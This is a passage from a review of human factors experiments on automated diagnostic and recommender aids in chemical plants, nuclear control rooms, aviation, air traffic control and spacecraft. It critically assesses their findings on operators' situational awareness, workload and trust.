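In an earlier experiment with essentially the same simulated task, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions with one that also carried out the actions unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed time. According to Manzey and colleagues, people with the more automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and did better when the automation later failed completely.

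Operators had different incentives to check under the two designs. With the fullest aid in the 2012 experiment, the repair began as soon as the student confirmed, so each second of checking delayed it. With the veto, the repair began at the end of the interval whether or not the operator had looked at anything, so a quick answer gained nothing. Under the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when p × L > C, the veto removed most of C, leaving only the time lost to other tasks.

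This explanation is plausible but untested. Manzey and colleagues note that the two aids in the 2002 experiment put people under different time pressure and that practice had strong effects, so something other than the degree of automation may have improved performance. The benefit of a veto must also depend on how long the operator has to use it. If the cooling-loop software shut valve 12 after 30 seconds, the operator would have time for the fifteen-second check of the tank level. If it shut the valve after ten seconds, it would act on a wrong diagnosis before the operator could finish the check.

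### An AI recommender in a formaldehyde plant

More recent experiments have tested aids based on machine learning. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe an experiment with 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, who ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The plant had 80 alarms spread over six sections. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, each person handled three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes:

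- The automatic control of the pressure in the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to regulate the nitrogen supply by hand.
- The nitrogen supply itself failed. The participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump power in the meantime.
- A temperature controller failed, and the manual control did not work either. The participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while many other alarms went off.

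The participants worked in four groups with different support. Two groups had procedures on paper, and one of these also had colours to mark the priority of each alarm. The third group had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had these plus an AI recommender.

The recommender has two parts. The first is an influence diagram, a probabilistic model of how causes, decisions and consequences in the plant depend on one another. It detects the fault, sometimes before any alarm, and picks the relevant steps of the procedure. The second uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns good control settings by trial and error, to supply an exact value for a valve or a temperature. As a safeguard, the participant sees this value only if it lies within the range that the influence diagram recommends. Because the system both diagnoses and recommends, the experiment can't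 separate the effects of the two.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared the last two groups, which differed only in whether they had the recommender. It reports 47 participants, but the group sizes it gives, 23 and 25, add up to 48. People with the recommender reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster and had fewer alarms to handle. The final consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about the same in both groups.

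The advantage shrank in the third scenario, which had the most alarms. The aided group became less accurate and rated their workload higher than before, and the two groups no longer differed significantly in speed. One reason may be that the reactor needed constant adjustment, so the recommended temperature kept changing while participants were also busy with alarms. They could not keep up with the advice, which would have worked well if the software had applied it directly.

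The recommender evidently made the work less frustrating, though it may not have made it less demanding. The average NASA-TLX score was lower with the recommender, and Abbas and colleagues treat this as a reduction in workload. But when they tested the scales separately, only frustration differed significantly, while the overall score and the ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort did not. The physiological data are also mixed, since the aided group had a lower pulse but higher skin conductance.

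Abbas and colleagues found that the group aided by the recommender scored lower on both measures of situational awareness than the group without it. Yet they claim in their abstract and conclusion that the recommender increased awareness. Their results fit better with the warning in their introduction that it could reduce awareness and encourage over-reliance.

The SART scores are weaker evidence than the other measure, because the difference in them was not significant and SART partly measures workload. Abbas and colleagues also give a formula for SART that omits the ratings of understanding, although the companion paper by Amazu and colleagues gives the usual formula.

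The SPAM difference was significant, but the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5 instead of timing them, as is usual with SPAM. They also asked the two groups different questions. Early in the scenario, participants without the recommender had to say which alarm needed attention first and why, while those with it had to say what the recommender's suggestion was about. Next, the first group explained why an alarm had gone off, while the second explained what the suggestion was and whether it was clear. A lower score on such questions is not good evidence that participants understood the plant less well.

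The third question is more informative because it was the same for both groups. It asked participants, after they had intervened, what would now change in the system and why. The aided group scored significantly lower on this question as well. The scorers knew who had the recommender, which could have influenced their marks, but this result is the experiment's best evidence that people who followed the recommender's advice were less able to anticipate what would happen next.

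The shortened procedures are a likely reason. A full procedure in this plant starts with troubleshooting steps, followed by control actions and an evaluation of the result. The recommender's version concentrates on the actions, so operators get to the right valve sooner but skip the steps in which they would have looked at the evidence.

Within the aided group, participants who kept closest to the recommended settings had higher SPAM scores. Two of the three questions they answered were about the recommender's suggestions, so anyone who was paying attention to the suggestions would have scored well. The higher scores are therefore not good evidence that following the recommender improves awareness.

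Trust can't be compared between the groups, because only people with the recommender rated it. They did so once, after all three scenarios. Those who trusted it more tended to react faster. Trust may have made them faster, but they may also have trusted the recommender more because it had worked well for them. One participant largely ignored the advice, relied on the procedures and failed, yet rated their trust in the recommender higher than a participant who had followed it successfully. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the participant who failed had realised the advice would have helped. A rating collected at the end may therefore reflect hindsight more than the trust that guided people's decisions during the fault.

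Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* that experimenters saw many participants prefer the on-screen procedures to the recommender, and that several did not notice its suggestions at first. Some turned to it only when they realised they no longer had time to work through a full procedure. Others tried to follow both at once. When the recommender's shorter instructions seemed to conflict with the full procedure, they became confused, lost trust in the recommender and stopped using it.

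Time pressure therefore led some people to turn to the aid, as in several of the laboratory experiments with deadlines. But it also made the aid harder to evaluate, because the people who most needed its advice had the least time to work out why it differed from the procedure. The measurement also added to the pressure, as some participants found the SPAM questions intrusive when they were short of time or facing many alarms.

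### Aids for nuclear operators

In a nuclear plant, diagnosing a fault largely means finding the right abnormal operating procedure, the instructions for a particular kind of disturbance. *A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures* (Hsieh, 2010) describes software that combines the plant's unusual symptoms to identify the most suitable procedure. In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues tested such an aid with 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, rather than with licensed crews.

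Abbas and colleagues report that the aid reduced errors and decision time by 25% each and increased decision accuracy by 18%. Participants also reported a lower mental workload and preferred working with the aid. The reduction in workload was clearer than in the formaldehyde experiment, perhaps because searching through many similar procedures is a large part of the job and the software took over that search. The experiment did not measure situational awareness, so it can't show whether participants who found the procedure sooner understood the fault any less.

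Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam-generator task. Two of the higher degrees, "consensual operation" and "high automation", scored best on combined effectiveness. Consensual operation usually means that the software acts once the operator agrees, which is how the fullest AutoCAMS aid worked. When its diagnoses were right, that aid also produced the fastest repairs and the lowest workload ratings. A combined score can rise when operators work faster even if they understand less, so the ranking does not show how either design affects situational awareness.

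## What did studies in aviation find?

Students who doubted a diagnosis in AutoCAMS could open another reading while the capsule drifted slowly out of range. Pilots often have less time, but they get some evidence without looking for it. A faulty aircraft may shake or handle badly, which ought to help them notice when an automated diagnosis is wrong. Air traffic controllers get no such physical warning, and their aids mostly predict conflicts between aircraft instead of diagnosing faults.

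### Does the feel of the aircraft expose a wrong diagnosis?

Ice on an aircraft's wing or tailplane can make that surface stall, or suddenly lose lift. The two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses. After a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. After a tailplane stall, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull it up and retract the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse.

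Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two kinds of icing aid on 27 commercial pilots. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four without ice. Nine pilots had a status display, which diagnosed the problem by showing where the ice was. Another nine had a command display, which recommended a response, and the remaining nine had no aid. The displays were right 70% of the time.

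Pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots without an aid when the information was right, but worse when it was wrong. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, including Sarter, 2002) gives the stall rates for both displays combined. Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time, while aided pilots stalled 18% of the time when the information was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong.

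At those rates the aid did more harm than good overall. If e is the share of approaches with wrong information, the stall rate with an aid is

0.18 + 0.71 × e.

When the aid is wrong 30% of the time, the overall stall rate is about 39%, compared with 30% for pilots flying unaided. The aid would have had to be wrong less than about 17% of the time to reduce stalls. Pilots might trust a more reliable aid more and check it less, but the stall rate with wrong advice was already 89%, so it could not have risen much further.

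The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that icing causes, so pilots with wrong information had physical evidence against it. This didn't protect them, partly because they could use the shaking to locate the ice only if they knew what it meant, for example that tailplane ice tends to shake the controls. As this explanation predicts, wrong information did particular harm in icing conditions unfamiliar to the pilots.

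Many pilots may lack the necessary knowledge. The same research programme sent a survey to 6,407 pilots at nine regional airlines and found gaps and misconceptions about icing in the 386 replies it analysed. Of those who replied, 93% relied mainly on looking for ice, although pilots can't always see the tailplane. Only a few mentioned other signs, such as a loss of airspeed or unusual trim adjustments by the autopilot. The exact percentages should carry little weight because only 6% of the pilots replied.

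The order of events probably mattered too. A pilot who has just read that there is ice on the wing may take an ambiguous shudder as confirmation, even if the ice is on the tailplane. Something similar may have happened to the AutoCAMS students who misremembered the nitrogen flow after accepting a wrong diagnosis.

Wrong information was especially harmful with the command display. Pilots with the status display could compare the stated location of the ice with how the aircraft felt, while pilots with only a recommended response first had to work out which kind of icing it implied. In AutoCAMS, every aid displayed the diagnosis, and adding recommendations made no detectable difference to commission errors. The added risk of a recommendation may therefore depend on whether the operator can also see the diagnosis.

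Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues made an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where the pilot must respond at once and may do better with a command display, despite the risk of a wrong action. The exception is reasonable, because a pilot in a stall has little time to work out the right response from the location of the ice. But Bragg and colleagues give no figures on how much time a command display saves, and the pilot also has no time to discover that the command is wrong.

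### The wrong engine at Kegworth

On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 flying from London to Belfast. The pilots felt heavy vibration and smelled burning. They throttled back the right engine, and the shuddering stopped. About two minutes after the trouble began, they shut the right engine down. The damaged left engine kept running at reduced power until the final approach to East Midlands Airport, when the crew needed more thrust and it failed. The aircraft crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

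Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the pilots had reacted too early and throttled back before taking in the engine instrument readings. The shuddering stopped because the left engine had settled at a lower power, but to the pilots this seemed to confirm that they had chosen the correct engine. The captain later began to review what they had seen, but a radio call interrupted him.

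A diagnostic aid would have had to identify the left engine as the faulty one within seconds, before the crew acted. It would also have had to keep showing that diagnosis after the shuddering stopped, when the pilots had seemingly good evidence that the right engine was at fault. It would probably have had to display the abnormal vibration reading beside the diagnosis to persuade them. The pilots would also have had to trust the aid over their own experience of the aircraft while handling many other tasks.

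Nobody can tell from the accident whether such an aid would have worked. The left engine's vibration gauge was already reading high, but the crew didn't use it. The gauge was small, and pilots had learned to distrust vibration gauges on older aircraft. A prominent diagnosis might have overcome both problems, or the crew might have missed or dismissed it too. The icing experiment also shows what could have happened if the aid had named the wrong engine.

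In the icing accident near Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994, the aircraft's flight recorder stored 96 measurements, including the position of the ailerons (the surfaces that control roll), according to Bragg and colleagues. Investigators needed these data to establish the cause, but the crew had no access to them in flight. An aid would have had to give this crew new evidence, whereas the Kegworth crew needed help noticing and interpreting evidence they already had.

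### Does it matter whether pilots can change the advice?

Automation can also advise pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness* (Dao, Brandt and colleagues, 2009) describes a NASA experiment that compared three ways of dealing with a predicted conflict. A cockpit display detected the conflict every time, and the experimenters told pilots that its detection was fully reliable. Pilots then had up to 90 seconds to implement a new route. In one condition they had to use the route that the automation recommended, in another they could modify it, and in the third they drew their own.

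After each three-minute trial, the pilots answered three questions about the traffic with the display still in view. As in SPAM, slower answers suggested poorer awareness. The analysis covered 12 airline pilots and excluded another five who had trouble learning the tools.

| How pilots chose the new route | Correct answers | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Had to use the recommended route | 73% | 27.2 s |
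| Could modify the recommended route | 69% | 19.6 s |
| Drew their own | 72% | 18.2 s |

The accuracy of pilots' answers did not differ significantly, but pilots answered more slowly when they couldn't change the recommended route. When they could change it, they answered about as fast as when they worked out the route themselves. So a recommendation didn't detectably reduce awareness as long as pilots could change it, which fits Endsley and Kiris's view that passive processing harms awareness.

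The order of the conditions weakens this result. Every pilot began with the route they couldn't change and learned to use the route-drawing tool afterwards. Dao and colleagues checked for learning by comparing the first and second halves of the opening block, and found no significant difference. But training with the drawing tool could have taught pilots to read the display better, and that improvement would appear only in the later blocks.

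Pilots did worst on questions about the future in all three conditions, answering 58% correctly, compared with 78% for both the past and the present. Dao and colleagues suggest that pilots may not have thought far ahead because the drawing tool warned them of conflicts along any route they tried. If so, a tool that predicts problems can reduce users' awareness of what will happen next, even when they make the final choice.

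### Conflict prediction in air traffic control

An air traffic controller's central task is to spot conflicts early enough to prevent them. An aid for this task predicts conflicts from aircraft positions and flight plans, so it belongs to the same stage of automation as diagnosis. The controller can check a prediction by looking at the same aircraft on the radar display.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested an automated aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft on experienced controllers. The experiments simulated "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots share responsibility for decisions about their routes. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second it was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without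 it.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, the aid had failed to point out this conflict, and controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than when working manually. The controllers therefore made an omission error, whereas the icing pilots had received wrong information. Verifying every alert would not have revealed the conflict, because the aid gave no alert for it. The controllers would have had to keep searching the whole display, which is the work the aid was meant to save.

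The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues classifies this research as showing no trend in workload, although the research's published abstract reports a reduction. The two reports could be consistent if different measures of workload gave different results, as they often do.

A larger simulation for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that a prediction tool could increase workload. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested 16 certified controllers on equipment that real control centres used. The controllers took turns as the radar controller, who directs the traffic, and the data controller, who plans ahead and assists.

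The simulation compared three sets of equipment, in light and heavy traffic:

- paper strips with details of each flight;
- electronic strips that also indicated conflicts;
- a tool that predicted conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and let controllers test a planned change before making it.

The most advanced tool evaluated controllers' plans but did not recommend any. Controllers reported a higher workload with more automation, and their trust also rose. Expert observers saw no difference in most aspects of performance, but in the others, controllers did better with more automation and lighter traffic.

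The findings on awareness are less clear. Willems and Heiney report in their abstract that more automation lowered awareness. In their executive summary, they say that awareness was lower with the intermediate equipment than with either the paper strips or the full tool, but also that some measures showed lower awareness with the full tool. They suggest that the tool's benefits made up for its drawbacks in light traffic but not in heavy traffic. Those drawbacks arose partly because the two controllers worked as a team. Eye tracking showed that more automation drew the data controller's attention from the radar display to the tool, while heavier traffic drew it back. Data controllers traditionally help the radar controller when traffic builds up, so they had to choose between giving that help and planning with the tool.

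Controllers also trusted the tool least in heavy traffic, when they most needed help. Its algorithms were the same in all conditions, which suggests that workload or frustration affected their trust. But the same algorithms can perform worse on harder problems, so the lower trust could have been reasonable if the tool's predictions were less useful in heavy traffic.

Lack of practice may explain much of the extra workload. The controllers had used paper strips for years, while the tool was new to them, and they rated the conditions with full automation as more difficult and less realistic. Even so, the simulation included a source of workload that most laboratory experiments leave out. The controllers had to find time to use the tool, as participants did with Boussemart's missile planner, while participants in most laboratory experiments only have to accept or reject advice.

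### What if automation takes over everything else?

Automation could do the controller's other work, leaving more time to look for conflicts, instead of predicting them. Edwards, Homola and colleagues tested this in *Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller* with eight retired controllers, who had worked for about 25 years on average. In each of four hour-long NASA simulations, the controllers had to detect conflicts without an aid. The automation did not diagnose conflicts, predict them or recommend how to resolve them.

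The experiment varied how much other work the controllers did. They had either no other tasks, routine tasks such as passing aircraft to the next sector, decisions about requests from pilots and other sectors, or both routine tasks and decisions. Traffic was about 20% above the normal maximum. Every three minutes the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 5 and then answered a SPAM question.

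As expected, controllers rated their workload lowest when they only had to detect conflicts (3.09) and highest when they did everything (3.71). But with only that task, they took longer to answer questions testing their situational awareness, and they averaged 340 seconds to report a conflict. Controllers who also did the routine tasks took 282 seconds, significantly less than in any other condition.

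The routine work may have kept controllers informed. To hand over an aircraft, a controller has to notice where it is and where it is going, so automating the handover removes a regular reason to look at it. This would explain why controllers were slower when they had less to do. Another explanation, from Edwards and colleagues, is that controllers with time to spare may deliberately wait to see whether a conflict develops, because intervening early could prove unnecessary. The longer detection times could then reflect good judgement, but this doesn't so easily explain why the controllers also answered the awareness questions more slowly.

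The researchers also tested whether workload and awareness affected performance in combination. They split the data by high and low workload and by fast and slow answers to the awareness questions, then compared how quickly controllers detected conflicts. With no other tasks, detection was slowest when awareness was poor and workload was low, but with routine tasks added, it was slowest when awareness was poor and workload was high. This would make sense if too little and too much work are both harmful when a controller has lost track of the traffic.

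But none of these differences was statistically significant, and the pattern changed again when controllers made decisions but did no routine work. Detection was then fastest when workload was low and awareness was poor. A pattern that reverses between conditions is weak evidence for a combined effect, especially with eight participants, though Edwards and colleagues think the trends recur often enough to deserve attention.

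Two of the reported average detection times are also inconsistent. In the condition with no other tasks, the average for the slowest group is reported as 324 seconds, but the average for the whole condition is reported as 340. An overall average can't exceed the average of its slowest group, so either the two calculations used different data or one contains an error.

### Who should decide when automation takes over?

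Some automation takes over tasks when the operator has too much to do. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators to find out how automation should do this. The aviators did the same four jobs as in the experiment by Ranes and colleagues. They monitored systems by responding to warning lights, and the resource they managed was fuel. A computer model estimated their workload from the tasks under way. The software did not diagnose faults, but in some conditions it recommended which tasks to automate.

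The experiment varied who decided on a handover and how much the display showed about the software. With voluntary handover, the software used a coloured switch to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided. With forced handover, the software made the change itself. The opaque display showed only the switches. The transparent display also had a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change, and it gave aviators some control over how the software made its choices. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations.

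| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload: NASA-TLX rating (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload: multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Awareness: SAGAT comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Awareness: SAGAT projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
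| Trust: rating of the system's performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Trust: gaze time on fuel management while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload (p = .002) and that the opaque one gave better comprehension and projection (p = .005). Transparency had no significant effect on trust (p = .098). Voluntary handover improved awareness (p < .001) and trust (p = .002). They therefore recommend using opaque displays and voluntary handover by default, and providing more information at selected times or on request.

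Their averages give little support to their conclusions about transparency. Workload ratings were almost the same in all four conditions. With the transparent display, aviators multitasked more efficiently and responded slightly better to the warning lights. Their pupils also dilated less, which usually indicates less mental effort. Comprehension was lower with the transparent display, as Vogl and colleagues say, but projection was much higher. The analysis reversed some performance scores so that higher values meant more workload, then combined the measures before testing them. A mistake about the direction of a score is one possible explanation for the contradiction. Until someone resolves it, the experiment is a poor basis for hiding information from pilots.

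The benefit of voluntary handover for comprehension is more consistent, since scores were higher with both displays. But one of the comprehension questions was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Aviators who had operated the switches themselves would remember this better, even if they understood the rest of the situation no better. The result may therefore show little more than that people keep track of automation more easily when they control it.

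Vogl and colleagues treated less time looking at an automated task as a sign of greater trust. Letting aviators choose what to automate reduced that time in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks and two displays, but raised ratings of the system's performance by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Aviators who chose what to automate may have trusted the automation more, or they may have handed over the tasks they least needed to watch. The experimenters had set the automation to score only about 80% on most tasks, so these aviators may also have been checking it too little.

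## Do the findings hold for experienced operators?

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis on degrees of automation tested anyone other than students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Experience could change the results in either direction. An operator who has dealt with hundreds of faults may notice that a diagnosis is wrong, or may find the cause just as fast without software. But someone who has worked for years with an aid that is nearly always right may have stopped checking it.

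### An assistant for spacecraft faults

Researchers at Texas A&M University have tested Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant for faults in a spacecraft's life-support system, on both students and professionals. They built it because astronauts far from Earth will have to deal with urgent faults without waiting for mission control. Daphne-AT alerts the crew when a reading such as the oxygen concentration leaves its normal range, suggests a cause, and recommends and displays a procedure for fixing the problem. Most of its answers come from a knowledge graph, a database of several hundred linked entries about components, faults and procedures.

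*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a test on 12 people with technical backgrounds and an average age of about 25. Each person worked on five urgent faults with Daphne-AT in one session and five without it in another, using a three-dimensional computer model of a NASA habitat.

| Average result | With Daphne-AT | Without Daphne-AT | p |
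|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 | .002 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 45.5 | 66.0 | .002 |
| Awareness (SART) | 5.19 | 4.41 | .052 |

More than 70% of the participants considered the assistant reliable and trustworthy. *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), the later journal article, reports that participants also needed less time when they used it.

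In 2022 the researchers called awareness "marginally higher" with the assistant, and in 2025 they reported no significant change in the total SART score. Both descriptions fit a p-value just above .05. In the journal article, they also reported that two of the three parts of SART improved, with participants rating the demand on their attention lower and their understanding higher. Both changes raise the total, so ratings of the third part, attentional supply, may have fallen and offset some of the gain, perhaps because the work was easier and people concentrated less. The ratings may also have varied too much for 12 people to show a clear difference in the total.

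The higher understanding ratings are the best evidence that the assistant improved awareness, because the demand ratings partly measure workload. But operators rated their own understanding, and people who have just fixed a fault have good reason to feel they understood it.

These participants resolved barely half of the faults on their own, so they had a lot to gain from help. By contrast, students in the AutoCAMS experiment identified about 91% of faults unaided after a day of training, which left an aid little room to improve their accuracy.

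### The same assistant in a NASA habitat

NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a habitat at the Johnson Space Center in Houston where crews of four live for 45 days as if they were on a space mission. The participants who used Daphne-AT there included NASA engineers and pilots. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, by Selva, Josan and colleagues, describes the first mission, which ran from October to December 2021. Each crew member handled six faults alone, and then the crew worked together on six that were more complex. They had the assistant for half of the faults in each phase.

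Daphne-AT did not significantly affect how long the HERA participants took to resolve faults, according to Texas A&M Engineering. This was disappointing after the first mission, when Selva and colleagues reported significant improvements in performance, workload and awareness in all their results so far, from both the laboratory and the habitat. But the first crew had only four people, so data from later crews could easily change the overall result.

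*Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports trust scores from the Jian questionnaire for both the laboratory and HERA. The laboratory participants averaged 30.67 (standard error 2.83). In HERA, 16 people averaged 25.95 (standard error 3.03) when they worked alone and 30.60 (standard error 3.14) when they worked as a crew. The scores are probably the ratings for the trust statements minus those for the distrust statements, which would make the maximum 44. If they were plain totals for all 12 statements, a score of 30 would mean that most people distrusted the assistant.

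It is tempting to conclude that the professionals trusted the assistant less than the students did. But the difference between the laboratory participants and the HERA participants working alone is 4.7 points, and its standard error is

√(2.83² + 3.03²) = 4.1.

Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The HERA participants' own scores rose by about the same amount when they worked as a crew. Discussing a diagnosis with colleagues might increase trust in it, but the group sessions also had harder faults and, at least in the first mission, came later.

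### Why did the time benefit disappear?

Daniel Selva, who leads the project, thinks that training and experience explain part of the difference. The HERA crews had more time with the assistant and more opportunities to resolve faults, and researchers can simulate only a limited number of faults. A person who recognises a fault from last week gains little from a diagnosis. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Practice with Daphne-AT should also have made the crews faster when they used it, so the explanation holds only if practice taught them more about the faults than about the assistant.

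The effect of professional experience is harder to isolate because the HERA participants differed from the students in both their careers and their practice with the task. Josan (2024), in *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy*, calls the students novices and the HERA participants experts, but a pilot or engineer is not necessarily an expert in life-support faults. An experiment would have to give both groups the same training to separate the effects of career and practice. In an early pilot study for the project (Selva, 2021, which has the same title as the later HERA report), five people had only one two-hour training session before they began.

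Small samples probably don't explain the whole difference. If Josan and colleagues used a paired t-test, their p-value of .002 for faults resolved means that the average improvement was about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the improvements. A sample of 16 would nearly always be enough to detect an effect that large. But small experiments often exaggerate the effects they detect, and the HERA result concerns time, which may vary more from one fault to the next. The HERA study could therefore have missed a modest benefit. The size of its sample is also unclear, because Texas A&M Engineering reports eight crews of four and Josan reports 16 people in four missions.

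Emergency charts could also have reduced the assistant's advantage, because a trained crew can quickly follow a chart from symptoms to the right procedure and has less to diagnose unaided. But the laboratory participants followed the same repair procedures as the HERA crews, so charts would explain the difference only if the crews had better ones or were better at using them.

The assistant was also less convenient to use in the habitat. Crew members needed to talk to it while their hands were busy with hardware, but speech recognition worked much worse than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022, *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*). The researchers eventually dropped the spoken and written conversation feature for that campaign.

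The tested version of Daphne-AT also couldn't accept observations from the crew. Some sensor readings fit either a clogged filter or a faulty sensor, an ambiguity like the one in the cooling-loop example. A crew member could find out which by looking at the filter, but couldn't enter the answer into Daphne-AT. An experienced crew probably loses more from this limitation than students do, because it has more observations worth reporting.

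The researchers planned a version that would ask for such observations, and Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) later tested explanations in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a more recent prototype that can ask a crew member or a robot to gather missing evidence and then revises its diagnosis. The prototype's developers have shown that its parts work together, but they have not yet measured its effect on diagnostic accuracy, workload or trust.

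### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the predictions of the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear crews. The crews used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant and its control room. They also had a computerised procedure system, software that guides operators through a procedure and can carry out steps for them. They worked with four degrees of automation, starting with manual execution. The software did not diagnose faults, so the results apply to automated diagnosis only indirectly.

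Each scenario began with a routine half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system, in which 16 pilot valves opened and closed. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the crew had to close a separate block valve instead. Later, a disturbance such as a steam leak triggered the relief system, and an automatic reactor shutdown then triggered it again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to stop the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant. Not all crews discovered this solution, and some that did were slow to apply it again.

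The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situational awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Yet the operators said they cooperated less well with the more automated versions and felt more out of the loop when using them.

The researchers measured awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been to the course of events, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Plant experts had made the same judgement in advance. The researchers scored each answer only as agreeing or disagreeing with the experts, and operators who agreed more often received a higher awareness score.

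The increase in awareness is less impressive than it first appears. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give its effect size as .30, compared with .20 for feeling out of the loop and .41 for cooperation. These are values of partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation that the degree of automation accounts for after setting aside stable differences between operators. For a comparison of all four conditions,

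partial η² = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂),

where F is the test statistic and df₁ and df₂ are its degrees of freedom. For awareness, F(3, 63) = 2.68, so the formula gives 8.04 / 71.04, or about .11. The published .30 comes from a separate test for a straight-line trend, while the other two values come from the comparison of all four conditions. A trend test is reasonable here, because the lumberjack effect predicts a steady decline. But on a like-for-like comparison, the degree of automation affected the operators' complaints more than it affected their awareness scores.

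Jamieson and Skraaning also draw on other evidence from professionals. Four experiments in the meta-analysis had non-student participants. Three of them measured awareness, and none of those three showed a trend. Only one of the four, by Metzger and Parasuraman, has a value for workload. That value is zero, which conflicts with the abstract of their paper.

Another nuclear experiment, from 2002, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient and found no effect on workload, situational awareness or how well people handled failures. But the degrees of freedom imply that only six people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial harmful effect. Most of the participants were also engineers who worked alone rather than licensed operators in crews.

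### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and other researchers behind the meta-analysis replied that the experiment with licensed crews did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Their strongest objection was that the effect concerns failures of the automation, but in this experiment a valve in the plant failed. The procedure system neither went blank nor recommended a wrong step. Working software that helps people manage faults might well improve their performance as it takes on more of the task, so the crews' success would not be surprising.

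They also argued that IPAQ partly measures general knowledge of the plant. In the cooling-loop example, an operator could correctly say afterwards that the tank level had been important without having known it was steady. With SAGAT, the operator would have to report the level itself, which operators need to know to catch a wrong diagnosis.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no measure of awareness has been adequately validated for process control. They also pointed out that the meta-analysis had freely included indirect measures of awareness, so IPAQ was being held to a stricter standard than the meta-analysis's own data. They are right about the inconsistency, but it doesn't make IPAQ a better measure.

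IPAQ's origin gives a little more reason to treat it as a measure of situational awareness. The researchers' colleagues had previously used eye tracking to record whether operators looked at the important parts of their displays, and those scores correlated moderately with answers in a test that froze the simulation. IPAQ was a quicker way to capture the same focus on important information. But the correlation supports the eye tracking rather than IPAQ, and operators can know what matters without having looked at it. Plant knowledge alone also can't easily explain the trend, because the same operators worked with all four degrees of automation. More automation may have given them more time to think about which readings mattered, which would have improved one part of awareness without necessarily improving their knowledge of the current values.

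The experiment also had only eight crews, so it could have missed real differences in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that its statistical power may have been somewhat low and added equivalent data from two more scenarios. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They put the power of the new analysis at .94, which is high, but power depends on the size of the effect being tested for. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible and could matter in a nuclear plant.

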